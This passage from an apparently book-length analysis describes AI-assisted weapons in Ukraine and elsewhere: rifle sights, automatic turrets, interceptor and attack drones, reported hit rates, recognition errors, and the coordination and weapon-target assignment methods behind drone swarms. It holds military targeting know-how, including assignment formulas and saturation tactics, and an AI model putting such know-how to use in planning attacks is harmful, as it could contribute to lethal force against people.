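### Rifle sights

Computer-aided rifle sights give the machine the smallest share of the decision. SMASH, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, combines a camera and a computer in a sight that fits on an ordinary rifle. The shooter marks a target, often a small drone, then holds down the trigger. The computer tracks the target, calculates how far ahead of it the barrel must point, and releases the shot only when the barrel points there.

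An unaided shooter has the same difficulty as a ship's gunner, because the target moves while the shot is in flight. If a drone 150 m away crosses the line of sight at 15 m/s and the bullet averages 800 m/s, the drone moves 2.8 m in the 0.19 seconds the bullet takes to arrive. That is more than nine times the width of a 30 cm drone. The shooter must aim that far ahead of the drone while his hands sway. The computer fires within milliseconds of the sway carrying the barrel across the right point, whereas a person who noticed that moment would react about a quarter of a second too late.

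With Smart Shooter's SMASH sight, the shooter chooses the target and decides to shoot, and the computer chooses only when the rifle fires. If the shooter releases the trigger before then, the rifle doesn't fire. A recognition error can do little harm because the shooter is looking at the target through the sight. The company advertises SMASH with the slogan "One Shot, One Hit", which is not a measured hit rate.

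### Gun turrets and interceptor drones

Some gun turrets also search for targets. In May 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described one that more than ten front-line units were using. It finds and tracks drones and calculates their flight paths. The operator confirms each engagement with a button, but the turret selects what the operator sees and when. The ministry recommends such guns against drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, because jammers can't block signals sent through a cable.

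By October 2026, Ukraine had installed 12 automatic machine-gun turrets in Kyiv to counter jet-powered Russian drones. Air force spokesman Yuriy Ignat said the turrets can detect targets and open fire without an operator's direct intervention, according to Babel's *Ukrainian military shoots down Russian jet UAVs from robotic turrets*. If crews use them that way, people decide only where a turret stands and when it is on, while the turret selects the target and when to fire. Ignat's statement does not establish how often the turrets fire unsupervised.

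The turrets aim ahead of the target, as Phalanx does. Radar first holds a steady track and a camera system then computes the point of interception, according to Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a reserve air force officer quoted in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). In CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*, Ignat put the range at a little over a kilometre and added that the weapon needs favourable conditions and a suitable angle of attack. A drone flying at 140 m/s would cover a kilometre in about seven seconds. Ukraine accepts these limits because most of its interceptor drones are too slow to catch jet drones, as The Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* points out.

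The results so far are not enough to calculate a hit rate. Vivdych (2026), in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*, reports the Defence Ministry's total for one month, but not the number of drones that flew past the turrets. The ministry also credited turrets in a private project with more than 60 targets, the same figure it had given two weeks earlier for all private teams, so at least one of the two descriptions is probably imprecise. Khrapchynskyi warned that even after a successful shot, the falling drone's warhead can explode at the height of people's windows.

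Interceptor drones chase the attacker instead of waiting for it. In the SkyFall test that Varenikova watched, the software detected a replica Shahed long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square on his screen. The pilot flew closer until he could make out the shape, approved the target by ordering the interceptor to follow it, and took his hands off the controls. The interceptor then tracked the target and steered itself until it was close enough for the pilot to approve the final attack by pressing a button.

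Other manufacturers' systems require one approval from the operator. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that the company MaXon had automated 95% of the interception process, with the automation starting after an operator selects the target and authorises the engagement. This figure measures how much of the process is automated, not how often the interceptors hit. By June 2026, SkyFall had counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since the previous November, among thousands of interceptions overall. By the company's count, then, people had steered nearly all its interceptors all the way to the target.

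### Attack drones

In 2025, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Lipa flew a Bumblebee drone, made by a venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, towards warehouses near the border village of Borysivka. A Russian drone team seemed to have moved in there, and jamming had already stopped two ordinary drones sent by another pilot. Lipa and his navigator compared the camera picture with a map, agreed on a building, and switched the drone to automatic. It lost its signal on the way down but still hit the building's wall. The New York Times couldn't establish whether anyone inside was hurt.

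The two men chose the building, and the machine controlled only the drone's path to it. With many of these systems, the pilot can call off the attack while the link lasts. In the newspaper's account of the test with the car, the pilot took back control just before impact each time. If the link has failed, the last human decision is to lock on to the target. When the drone starts from 2 km away, that decision comes perhaps a minute or more before the explosion.

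DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, calls this the first level of autonomy, at which a person picks every target. It reported in October 2025 that Ukraine deliberately has people choose the targets for long-range drone strikes, because the drones spend hours over civilian areas.

The Hornet, a winged attack drone with a range of more than 200 km, doesn't seem to fit that rule. A defence source told Janes (2026), a military publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes involved AI guidance and targeting. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, said Ukraine can launch hundreds towards a rough area and let the AI direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War also said the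 drone can select its own target (Modern Ghana, *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*).

If Brown and Barros are right, a person chooses the area and the kind of target, such as trucks, and the machine chooses which one to attack. That would make the Hornet an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The Ukrainian government maintains that a human still decides on every strike, which could also be true if it counts the launch as the decision. Brown and Barros are outside analysts, and neither has described an operator's procedure, so someone may confirm each target whenever the link allows. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a clearer case, in which ten drones reportedly attacked without any human involvement in choosing targets, but Kyiv hasn't confirmed it.

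### How often guided drones hit

CSIS collected estimates for drones with and without automatic terminal guidance. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* relays a report by the French newspaper Le Monde about two units that tried the TFL-1. DroneXL (2026) reproduces a figure for the Bumblebee from a sales pamphlet. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes the rules of the only official trial among these sources, which took place in 2026. Brave1 is the government's defence technology hub.

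| Drone and setting | Hits | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, most small FPV drones | 10–15% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| Manual, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| Automatic final approach | 70–80% | Soldiers and manufacturers, to CSIS |
| Bumblebee | Over 70% | Manufacturer's pamphlet, in DroneXL |
| TFL-1, first unit's tests | 10 of 10 | The unit, in Velhan |
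| TFL-1, second unit in combat | About 10 of 20 | A pilot, in Velhan |
| Seven makes in an official trial | At least 2 of 3 for six makes | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, a buyer |

CSIS concludes that automatic guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but the gain depends heavily on the pilot. The success rate would rise about five- to eightfold from the 10–15% of ordinary missions, but only by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7 for a highly skilled pilot. These figures date from around the end of 2024, earlier than most of the others, and some of the people who supplied them sell guidance systems. They agree with another figure in the study, that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine, but this is weak confirmation because both came from the same kind of interviews.

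The results from the two units using TFL-1 show how much its hit rate depends on the setting. One unit hit with every launch in its tests, while the Nemesis brigade hit with about half of its first 20 launches in combat. That combat rate is several times the ordinary rate for manual piloting but no better than that of the best pilots. The developers claim two to four times as many hits for about 10% more money, but Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data.

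In the official trial, each drone flew 2 km, locked on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away, and had to hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. Manufacturers needed two hits in at most three attempts to pass, and six of seven did. The trial is better evidence than a manufacturer's pamphlet because it had common rules and an organiser with nothing to sell. But three attempts are very few, and if every manufacturer's drone had hit 60% of the time, six or more would still have passed in almost a quarter of such trials. The ministry also published no results for pilots steering by hand over the same course, so the trial doesn't measure what the automation added.

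The ministry adds that successful AI-guided strikes increased tenfold between the start of 2026 and the trial. Flying ten times as many guided drones could produce that increase with no change in accuracy.

Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times in 2025 that the AI weapons were brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This is compatible with the better figures if the pilots' main problem is jamming. A good pilot may steer better than the software while he has a clear picture, but hit less often overall because jamming cuts off that picture. In 2024, The Christian Science Monitor reported an official's estimate that most units hit with 30–50% of their drones and new pilots with as few as 10%. He blamed mainly jamming, and forecast about 80% with AI.

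In all these figures, a hit means that the drone reached what the operator had marked, or came reasonably close to it. If the operator marked the wrong house, a drone that flew into it still counts as a hit. The hit rates therefore support the claim that automatic guidance gets more drones to the marked object, but not that AI identifies targets better than people do.

### What the camera gets wrong

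A network performs best on images that resemble its training images. Fog, rain, snow and darkness hide the details it relies on, as do the dense towns of eastern Ukraine, according to CSIS's interviewees. The test in which a drone chased a car was easier because it took place in daylight, the car drove slowly, no branches or power lines were in the way, and there were no other cars to confuse with the target.

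Both armies also deliberately make targets harder to recognise by putting out inflatable tanks and fake artillery and covering real vehicles with nets. Developers retrain their networks on recent footage, but each new decoy leaves a network out of date until the next update. The team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises aircraft and drones by their sound, for example, needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type of drone. Armed forces therefore have to monitor a system after delivery to keep it accurate, but they don't always plan for this. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten American military AI projects, several of which identify targets or process surveillance. Officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's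 guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

Confidence scores can hide these failures. The network computes the score from the image, and a score of 0.95 does not necessarily mean a 95% chance of being right. Engineers can test this on a large set of labelled images by counting how many of the objects with scores near 0.95 were identified correctly. If 95% were, those scores are reliable for images of that kind. In snow, or over another landscape, the share may fall to 70% while the scores stay just as high. A network that knows only tanks, trucks and cars can also give a combine harvester a high score as a tank, because it has no category for harvesters. The Cipher Brief recommends showing reviewers confidence scores so that they can concentrate on doubtful cases, but this would help with the harvester only if its score were low.

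Repeating the detection over several frames helps less than it would if errors were independent, because a harvester that looks like a tank in one frame looks almost the same a thirtieth of a second later. With independent errors, an object with a 1% chance of being misidentified in each frame would be misidentified three times in a row once in a million cases.

Some distinctions that matter in war can't be seen in an image. Both armies in Ukraine use vehicles of the same Soviet designs, and telling friendly soldiers from enemy ones remains a major challenge, Varenikova reports. An engineer who works with guided drones told Le Monde that even recognising a soldier on foot is extremely difficult without advanced optics. ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition module, has labels for infantry, minivans and civilian cars as well as tanks, but the label doesn't show whether a minivan is carrying ammunition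 or civilians.

Surrender is even harder to recognise. The law of war forbids attacking someone who has clearly given up or is too badly wounded to fight, but the sign may be a gesture, a dropped rifle, or what the person did a minute earlier. Asked about this problem in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Ukraine's deputy defence minister said that a human should make the final decision, though AI would make that decision easier. If a drone has lost its link, that human can't see a white flag raised after the drone locks on to its target. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who similarly fears that an error on a long flight could lead a drone to attack civilians or friendly troops.

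### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if real targets are rare. Suppose a drone force searches a region with 10,000 objects that resemble vehicles, 50 of them armed vehicles. If the network detects 95% of the armed vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects, it will find 47 or 48 armed vehicles and raise about 100 false alarms, so about two out of three alarms will be false.

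The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = p d / (p d + (1 − p) f)

where p is the share of real targets among all objects, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With the same network and an armoured force in which 500 of 1,000 objects are armed vehicles, there are 475 right alarms and 5 wrong ones, so 99% are right. A test on a range full of tanks therefore reveals little about how the weapon would do on a motorway. To make nine out of ten alarms right in the first region, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 1,900.

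A published error rate means little unless readers know what it is a percentage of. According to CSIS, Zvook has a false-positive rate of 1.6%. That is an excellent result if it means that 1.6% of alerts are false. If it means that 1.6% of all harmless sounds trigger an alert, users would get far too many false alarms, because microphones pick up far more cars and birds than missiles.

A human reviewer can catch many of the false alarms. If the reviewer rejects 90% of the false alarms and accepts 95% of the real ones, about 45 real targets and 10 false ones remain. This assumes that the reviewer and the network make different mistakes, and that the reviewer doesn't simply trust the machine. When a drone loses its link and picks a truck by itself, nobody reviews the choice, so each of the 100 false alarms could lead to an attack.

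People misidentify targets as well. According to CSIS, the decoys and bad weather that mislead the networks also mislead trained drone operators, and The New York Times notes that guided missiles and bombs under human control have often hit the wrong places and killed civilians. On 29 August 2021, American drone crews and analysts followed a white Toyota through Kabul for about eight hours. They mistook an aid worker for a militant and the water containers he was loading for explosives, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. They had good cameras and far more time than the automatic-defence crews in this chapter. A better image recogniser wouldn't have saved the family, because the crews and analysts had identified the car correctly but misjudged the man and what he was loading.

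A fair comparison would show the same footage to pilots and to a neural network and count how many wrong targets each would attack, which published hit rates don't measure. It would also have to account for shared mistakes, because a thousand drones with the same software will tend to make the same mistake about a vehicle, whereas two pilots may disagree about it.

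## How a drone swarm shares information and divides targets

A single guided drone only has to reach the object its operator marked. Drones that work as a group must also avoid hitting one another, combine their camera data, and divide the targets so that several drones don't attack the same one. Engineers usually build these abilities as separate layers of software, because a drone has to correct its movement many times a second, while target assignments can stay the same for several seconds.

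Armed forces want drone swarms partly to reduce the number of people needed to run drones. Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it flies a pre-programmed path, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times.

### Rules for moving together

In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds published a program that made animated birds fly like a real flock. It contained no plan for the flock as a whole. Each bird took account only of its nearest neighbours. A separation rule steered it away from neighbours that came too close, an alignment rule turned it towards their average heading and speed, and a cohesion rule drew it towards their average position. At every time step the program added up the corrections:

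change in velocity = a × separation + b × alignment + c × cohesion

The weights a, b and c shape the flock. The birds bunch up and risk colliding if c is large, and the flock breaks apart at the first obstacle if c is small.

Drone designers have adapted the idea. In a simulation study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, use one formula for both separation and cohesion between two drones:

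pull = (1/r) × (1 − d/r)

Here r is the distance between two drones and d is the distance they should keep, which the study sets at 2 units. At that distance the force between them is zero. At 2.5 units they attract each other weakly, with a strength of 0.08, and at 1 unit they repel each other with a strength of 1. Beyond 3 units they have no effect on each other. The strong repulsion makes sense because a collision destroys two drones, while a gap can close later. All the drones on one side steer towards a common point, which lines them up in much the same way as an alignment rule would, although the model has no such rule.

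Such rules can decide a fight in ways that are hard to predict. In one simulated engagement, 40 attackers met 40 defenders with identical weapons. The attackers steered away from any defender within a distance of 6 units, while the defenders did not avoid attackers. As a result, the attackers spread out, flew around the defenders and drew them into a chase from behind. They then destroyed every defender and the unit it was protecting, although they had no rule for outflanking.

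Clark and colleagues simulated the fight with many combinations of numbers, ranges and rates of fire. The number of defenders needed rose in proportion to the number of attackers, but doubling every defender's rate of fire reduced that number by only about a third. In this model, doubling the number of drones therefore helps more than doubling each one's rate of fire. They stress that these relationships come from their model and may not hold for real aircraft.

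Movement rules depend less on radio than the other layers do, because a drone can in principle watch its neighbours with a camera. But these rules only keep the group together and don't determine which target each drone attacks. Drones can also fly in a neat formation without coordinating. Those in a light show, for example, typically follow paths computed beforehand, and would stay on them even if a neighbour crashed.

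### Building a shared picture

Each drone sees a small part of the ground and makes its own errors about where things are. The drones can combine their views without a central computer if each one repeatedly moves its estimate towards those of its neighbours.

Suppose that four drones fly in a line above a road, and each can reach only the drones next to it by radio. All four see the same parked truck. Drone A puts it 100 m along the road, B at 104 m, C at 108 m and D at 120 m. In each round, every drone applies this rule:

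new estimate = own estimate + ⅓ × sum of (neighbour's estimate − own estimate)

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 104 | 108 | 120 |
| 1 | 101.3 | 104.0 | 110.7 | 116.0 |
| 2 | 102.2 | 105.3 | 110.2 | 114.2 |
| 10 | 106.9 | 107.6 | 108.4 | 109.1 |

After ten rounds, all four estimates lie within about a metre of 108 m, the average of the original four, although A and D never exchanged a message. The drones can still agree on the wrong place, as they will if jamming has shifted all their satellite positions in the same direction.

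Agreement also takes time. At ten rounds a second, the drones in the example need one second to agree, and a car at 50 km/h moves 14 m in that time. Drones therefore have to exchange tracks that include velocity, so that each can work out where the car is now. Doubling the number of drones in the line roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed. Extra radio links would speed up agreement, but they all share the same limited radio spectrum, and the number of possible links rises from 45 with 10 drones to 4,950 with 100. According to The Straits Times, some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, largely because mesh networks, in which drones pass on one another's data, are hard to scale up.

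A plain average gives a blurred view from far away as much weight as a sharp one from nearby. Better software weights each report by its certainty, as the Kalman filter does, so a report with a typical error of 5 m counts four times as much as one with an error of 10 m. This works only if the reports are independent. When drones relay reports, the same one can reach a drone several times by different routes. If a drone receives a report with a 10 m error four times and treats the copies as separate observations, it will calculate an error of only 5 m, although no camera has looked at the truck again. Designers can prevent this by labelling each report with its origin, which makes the messages longer.

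The drones must also work out which reports concern the same object. If two drones' estimates of their own positions are each off by 30 m in opposite directions, one truck may appear in the shared picture as two, and the swarm may send a drone to each. An enemy who corrupts the shared picture could cause worse errors.

Combining views from several drones can improve target recognition as well as estimates of a target's position. Suppose three drones each recognise 95% of armoured vehicles and wrongly flag 1% of harmless objects. If all three must agree before the group attacks, they will recognise 86% of the armoured vehicles and flag one harmless object in a million. If two out of three are enough, they will recognise 99.3% and flag about three harmless objects in 10,000. These figures assume that the drones make mistakes independently. Voting helps less if all three run the same neural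 network, because they are then likely to make the same mistakes.

The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) describes the unanimity rule as close to how small Ukrainian drone teams worked early in the war, with people confirming each step. Engineers and commanders choose the combining rule long before the drones take off, which matters in determining who is responsible.

Drones that share what they find can search an area with far fewer vehicles. In a second set of simulations, Clark and colleagues sent 4 to 20 underwater drones to search an area with sonar. Each drone swept its own strip back and forth, and a random event could destroy it at any time. A lost drone's data disappeared with it unless the drones could communicate, in which case neighbours exchanged data when they met at the edge of their strips, and the survivors divided up the missing part. Drones that didn't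 communicate needed about three times the effective swarm size of those that did to search 20% of the area, and about ten times to search 80%. Effective swarm size combines the number of drones with their speed, sonar range and loss rate.

If the sonar reaches 10 m and drones survive for 10 km on average, the study's formula gives about 11 drones for a full search of one square kilometre when they communicate, and more than 100 when they don't. The second number is extrapolated from much smaller simulated fleets. The model also assumes that news of a loss reaches the whole fleet instantly, so it probably overstates the benefit of communication.

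### Central control, leaders and equals

Any of these layers can run on one computer or on many. Under central control, a computer on the ground or in a command vehicle receives all the reports and sends each drone its orders. With all the information, it can divide targets better than any single drone could, and a person can step in at one place. But it needs a working link to every drone, and it can't easily tell a jammed drone from a destroyed one. If it mistakes one for the other, it either sends a second drone to a target that the first is about to hit or leaves a target with no drone assigned to it.

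A group with a leader needs less radio traffic, because the followers only have to hear or see the leader. Russia's V2U attack drones reportedly do this by sight. The Straits Times describes wings painted in different colours, where a red drone might attack the highest-priority target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red one's target. Jamming can't block these visual cues, but cloud or a badly timed turn can. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may take over its target too early, and the drones following behind may then move up a target too.

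In a distributed swarm, each drone works out its own task by running the same procedure on the same shared data, so losing any one drone doesn't stop the group. The weakness of this approach is that two drones with different data can reach different answers.

| Arrangement | One drone loses its link | The central computer or leader fails | The network splits in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | The drone follows a pre-set fallback, such as circling or flying home | Every drone follows its fallback | The half without the centre stops coordinating |
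| Leader with followers | The drone keeps its last order or follows by sight | A pre-set successor takes over, or the group breaks up | The half without the leader needs a successor |
| Distributed control | The other drones share out its task | Does not apply | Both halves continue, but may attack one target twice and miss another |

Designers often mix the arrangements. In an Oklahoma test, the American company Shield AI's Hivemind software used a large drone as a relay for faster attack drones. When jamming blocked the direct signal from the ground, the relay passed on new tasks, according to InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), which retells another outlet's report. Larger groups can have several levels of command. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report that their company's layered software coordinated teams of 200 aircraft, though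 only in simulation.

### Choosing which weapon attacks which target

If ten drones each choose one of ten targets at random, on average three or four targets get no drone, while others get two or more. With a 60% chance of a hit per drone, the group would destroy 4.6 targets on average. If each drone took a different target, the average would rise to 6.

Deciding who takes what is the weapon-target assignment problem, which researchers have studied since 1958. The usual aim is to minimise the value that survives:

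minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

The letter i numbers the weapons and j numbers the targets. Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys target j. In the plan, xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 if it doesn't. Each weapon can go to one target at most. ∏ multiplies the factors for all weapons, which gives the chance that every weapon sent to a target fails. A weapon sent elsewhere has an exponent of 0, so its factor is 1. Σ adds up the results for all targets.

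A defence can use the same formula. The targets are then the incoming attackers, and each one's value is the damage it would do if it got through. Suppose a defence has three interceptors, each with a 0.6 chance of a hit, against a missile worth 10 and a drone worth 4. If two interceptors are aimed at the missile, the chance that both miss is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the expected loss from the missile is 10 × 0.16 = 1.6. Aiming the third at the drone cuts the expected loss from the drone to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The total is 3.2, which is lower than for any other division. The last column shows the same calculation for a drone worth only 1.

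| Interceptors for the missile | Interceptors for the drone | Expected loss, drone worth 4 | Expected loss, drone worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4.64 | **1.64** |
| 2 | 1 | **3.20** | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.64 | 4.16 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.26 | 10.06 |

With the drone valued at 1, all three interceptors should go to the missile, and the drone gets through unopposed. The best assignment changes at a value of 1.6, so an officer who enters 1.5 instead of 1.7 has decided, perhaps without realising it, not to defend whatever the drone is heading for. Although the calculation is objective, people choose the values, and they have to rate a barracks, a radar and a block of flats on a single scale, usually long before the attack.

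The best plan also depends on the hit probabilities. If the true chance of a hit is 0.3 instead of 0.6, sending two interceptors at the missile leaves an expected loss of 7.7, slightly worse than the 7.4 from sending all three. Multiplying the miss probabilities also assumes that interceptors fail independently, but a second shot adds little if the same decoy fools them all.

*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), a paper supported by Australia's defence research agency, adds the cost of each weapon to the calculation. In the example, the first interceptor sent at the missile reduces the expected loss by 6, and each of the other two reduces it by 2.4. If an interceptor costs 3 on the same scale, the best plan is to fire one and keep two. The paper also states that better assignment minimises collateral damage, but its formula has no term for such damage. The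 software would avoid bystanders only if its designers added one or ruled out certain targets beforehand.

### Fast answers that are good enough

With three interceptors and two attackers, a computer can check every plan. With 10 different weapons and 10 targets, there are about 26 billion plans, including those that hold some weapons back. With 20 of each, there are about 3 × 10²⁶, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need almost nine billion years. Better exact methods rule out most plans without checking each one and can solve fairly large cases, but their running time is hard to predict. Mammadov and colleagues note that a 1986 paper showed the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is always exact and stays fast as the numbers grow.

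A defence with seconds to act uses approximate methods instead. A greedy method picks the pairing of weapon and target that reduces the expected loss most, fixes it, and repeats. In the example with a drone worth 4, it first sends an interceptor at the missile, which reduces the expected loss by 6. The next interceptor would reduce it by 2.4 against either attacker, so the method assigns it to one and the last interceptor to the other, which gives the best plan. With 20 weapons and 20 targets, the greedy method needs at most 8,000 comparisons.

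The greedy method can go wrong when weapons differ. Suppose an eastern and a western missile would each cause a loss of 10 if they got through. Interceptor A has a 0.9 chance of stopping the eastern missile and a 0.8 chance of stopping the western one, while interceptor B has a 0.8 chance against the eastern missile but only 0.1 against the western one. The greedy method first assigns A to the eastern missile, because that is the largest single gain. B then has to take the western missile, and the expected loss is 10. Sending A west and B east would lower it to 4. Mathematicians have proved that, if weapons cost nothing, the greedy method always achieves at least half of the best possible reduction in expected loss.

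A group of drones can also divide targets by auction, without a central computer. Each drone calculates how much it could reduce the expected loss and sends that number to the others as a bid. The highest bidder for a target gets it. The drones transmit only their bids, so none needs to know the others' weapons.

The older auction method that Mammadov and colleagues started from assigns at most one drone to each target, so it can't send two interceptors at a dangerous missile. If it allowed several, their bids could add up to more than the target is worth. In the example, all three interceptors would initially bid 6 for the missile, because each calculates its bid as if it were alone. Accepting all three bids would count as a reduction of 18 from a missile worth 10.

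The new method accepts the highest bid and deletes every other bid that involves the same weapon or the same target. Interceptor A gets the missile, and B gets the drone with a bid of 2.4. C has no valid bid left, so it recalculates. A second interceptor would reduce the expected loss from the missile by 2.4 and from the drone by 0.96, so C takes the missile. After two rounds of messages, the interceptors have found the best plan. The gains from bids on different targets provably add up, so the group can safely accept many of them in the same round.

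Fewer rounds mean less delay and fewer radio signals that could reveal where the drones are. The authors compared their method with two others on 100 random problems with up to 30 targets, 15 drones or other platforms, and 10 weapons on each platform. Their method usually found a better plan after one round than the others did after three to six. In small problems, with at most five targets and nine weapons, it came very close to the optimum within one or two rounds. Nobody computed the optimum for the large problems, so it is unknown how close the method came in those. One of the other two methods was the older one that can send only one weapon to each target, and the authors acknowledge that this put it at a disadvantage.

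All of this happened in simulation, with targets that stayed the same throughout. The method also requires each drone to wait until the bids of all the others have arrived, directly or through relays. The paper criticises a competing method for relying on synchronised rounds, but its own method has the same weakness. If jamming silences one drone, the rest would wait for it unless designers add a time limit. Even then, some drones might hold bids that others never received, and two of them could work out different plans without detecting the disagreement.

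### When there are more attackers than shots

A saturation attack is meant to make the defence run out of shots, after which no method of assignment helps much. In the earlier example with three interceptors, if each attacker is worth 10, the defence can fire all three at a single attacker, and the expected loss is 0.64. The expected loss rises to 5.6 with two attackers and 12 with three. Each additional attacker adds its full 10 because there is nothing left to fire at it. Against six, the expected loss is 42 out of 60, even with a perfect plan.

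A defence can also run out of time while it still has ammunition. China's Atlas swarm system launches one drone every three seconds, according to Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026), an Azerbaijani news article based on Chinese state media. If a vehicle launched its 48 drones at that rate and they arrived with the same spacing, the attack would last less than two and a half minutes. A gun that needed six seconds per drone could engage only about half of them. If the first drones circled until the last caught up and they all attacked together, the gun would engage even fewer.

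SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes the usual plan for a swarm as an attack in waves from several directions. Defenders then have to turn their sensors and guns back and forth, which lengthens each engagement. They try to make each shot faster and cheaper, or use a weapon that affects many drones at once, such as the Chinese microwave weapon the article mentions.

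Cheap drones also change the calculation when it includes the cost of weapons. HuffPost Greece reports that the American LUCAS, a copy of the Iranian Shahed, costs about $35,000, much less than a missile with a similar range. A defender who fires an expensive missile at each drone may shoot down every one and still be unable to afford to defend against the next attack.

Drones can saturate a defence without exchanging messages if their operators time the launches well enough for them to arrive together. Drones that coordinate can also adapt when the defence shoots some of them down, because the survivors can take over the most valuable targets assigned to the lost drones.

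### From field trials to combat

The best-known early effort was OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and meant to let infantry in cities use swarms of 250 or more small drones and ground robots. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) call the completed programme an influential precursor because it combined an open software design, ways for people to direct a swarm, and repeated live experiments with large groups of mixed vehicles. A more recent British project gave the army a test bed of eight drones. Borghoff and colleagues also say that public descriptions of today's military swarm software contain little evidence of precisely specified coordination rules, so outsiders can rarely check how a system divides its tasks.

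In the Service Academies Swarm Challenge, a live contest between the US service academies, each team flew up to 25 drones with simulated weapons. Teams could let each drone chase the nearest enemy, or use a shared procedure that never sent two drones after the same one. The drones could steer towards an enemy's current position or towards the point where they would intercept it. Clark and colleagues reported that the shared procedure and steering towards the interception point each worked better than the alternative.

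Live flights are too expensive to repeat with hundreds of combinations, so Clark and colleagues simulated a similar method. In their third scenario, attackers scatter and the defenders have to catch them all. The software assigns the farthest attacker to the nearest defender, then does the same for the next, and revises the whole list at every time step. Up to a certain number of attackers, the defenders need little extra time for each one added. Doubling the number of defenders almost tripled that limit. A slower program that planned all the flight paths together did better still, and in one case needed five defenders where the simple method used ten. Both results depend on every defender knowing where everyone is. Clark and colleagues leave the main problems in war, which are lost messages, delays and limited bandwidth, to future work.

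The systems in service are much simpler. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile entered service more than 20 years ago. Crews can fire it in a salvo in which the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second the next, and so on. The Straits Times counts this as the simplest kind of swarm. The fixed order keeps missiles from attacking the same target, but it doesn't require them to react to one another. The V2U goes a step further because each drone reacts to what it sees another drone do.

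The newspaper describes two Ukrainian systems in use on a small scale. Pasika, from the company Sine Engineering, lets small drones find their own way to an area and circle there while they communicate by radio. They attack when the operator assigns them targets. A National Guard operator said it was very effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have been too fast to stop with individual drones. Software from another company, Swarmer, reportedly had its first success in September 2025, when one operator used a scout drone to find a target and two bomber drones attacked it automatically. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones.

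In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026) describe software that picks the best-placed drone for a task by its location, payload and chance of survival, while a person confirms the target and makes the final decision to attack. Fink and Westlake help to develop such systems. They report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but they don't say how many of these involved several drones coordinating with each other.

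Auterion's Nemyx software comes closer to the target reassignment that makes a swarm hard to stop. Drones running it attack targets in order of priority, and if one drone is lost, another takes over its target, according to the company's head. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video of several drones using the software to hit targets in quick succession. Ukraine may already be using it, according to The Straits Times.

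Reports can easily mistake LUCAS, a drone in service, for a swarm in service. American forces launched many of these drones at Iran in 2026, but the attacks are evidence about cheap drones in large numbers, not about swarms. In May, Shield AI (2026) announced that the Pentagon had chosen its Hivemind software to let the drones coordinate, and that one operator would command a group in a demonstration in the autumn. The operator would steer a lead drone and the others would follow, HuffPost Greece reports. A Pentagon official called the work an "initial step to integrate and assess" the software, as quoted in Defense Daily's *Shield AI’s AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy*. In October, The Vanguard USA's *Army models LUCAS one-way attack drones against A2/AD* still described swarming as something LUCAS was due to receive.

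On 26 October 2026, Hivemind also helped several of the US Air Force's semi-autonomous combat drones fly as a group for the first time and practise air combat manoeuvres. Shield AI didn't say how many drones took part, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*.

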